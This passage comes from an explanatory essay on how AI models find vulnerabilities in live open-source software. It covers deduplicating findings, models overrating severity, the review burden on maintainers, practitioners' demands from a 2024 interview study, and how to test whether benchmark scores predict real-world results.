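Snippet tests also remove duplicates before the model sees anything. Searching live software constantly produces duplicates, because one mistake can cause several crashes and other people may be searching the same code. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. Delays in reporting create another kind of duplicate. Garrity found that developers had already patched 18 flaws by the time Anthropic reported them.

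The next task is ranking, since a maintainer with hundreds of reports needs to know which to read first. Models are still poor at this. Garrity reports that, among findings both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called only 51.3% that. In Echo's comparison, the models rated 45% of the issues high or critical, and only 26% kept such a rating after testing. Mitchell describes one issue that GLM-5.3 called critical, Mythos called high and GPT-5.6 Sol considered documented behaviour. Echo's tests showed it was low severity.

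Then the maintainer has to accept the report. Reviewing reports takes time even when they are wrong, and it can change how a project handles security. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues because of an "avalanche" of reports, a word KIberblick quotes. KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search, checking every finding before reporting it and including a proof. It says developers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The site has an interest in presenting its method well, and small batches are easier for maintainers to handle, but the result supports the case for checking before reporting.

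Releasing the fix also takes work. For each flaw, pancake had to reproduce the bug, assess its impact, identify the change that introduced it, check that the repair covered related cases and write an advisory to warn users, who are protected only if they install the patch. The maintainer wrote a new tool just to manage the advisories.

### What practitioners asked for

Security teams had described several of these gaps before agents became common. For *Bridging the Gap* (2024), Wan, Saxe and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners for half an hour each to learn why companies rarely used academic models to find and fix flaws. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, and they acknowledge that other companies may have different priorities.

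One complaint was that researchers tried to cover every kind of flaw with a single model. Large companies often have separate teams for different kinds of flaw, so they would rather have a tool that is excellent at one serious kind than one that is average at all of them. A benchmark's average score can hide how well a tool handles the kind a team works on.

Practitioners also wanted tools they could adapt to their own code, security standards and existing software. But Wan and colleagues cite a review of 55 papers on detecting flaws with deep learning, only 25.5% of which provided a public tool, and some of those tools didn't work.

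The third concern was cost, especially the cost of false alarms. Wan and colleagues write that a company is unlikely to adopt a model that raises ten false alarms for every moderate flaw it finds. They criticize datasets in which half the functions are vulnerable, because such datasets hide this problem.

The researchers suggested that evaluations should use realistic proportions of safe code and count the labour a tool saves. Agents have since met some of these demands. Developers can adapt an agent with plain-language instructions, as pancake did, and requiring a working proof of concept removes many false alarms before anyone reads the report. Studies now often publish the cost of running a model, but they seldom measure the time maintainers spend on its findings, which worried practitioners most.

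### The missing comparison

None of the research described so far measures how well a model's benchmark score predicts its results on live software. Epoch AI, which looked at both, comes closest. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It also counted serious flaws at 21 organisations, and the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

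Both measures rose when Mythos appeared, but this is weak evidence that one predicts the other. Most of the benchmarks in the index test carrying out attacks rather than finding flaws in code, and spending on searches for flaws rose at the same time.

In the project-scale study by Li, Jiang and colleagues, Claude Code found more of the known flaws than Codex, but Codex found more real flaws in current projects. This suggests that scores on known flaws may not predict results on live software, but two agents are far too few to establish a general pattern.

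To test the link properly, researchers would run perhaps ten or more models with widely different benchmark scores several times each on the same live projects, with the same tools and budget. Maintainers would judge the findings without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers would then count accepted flaws, rejected reports, hours of review and released fixes. Echo's comparison has part of this design, but three models are too few for a correlation. The benchmark would also have to be hard enough to separate the strong models, because if they all score close to 100%, their scores can't predict which of them will do better on live software.
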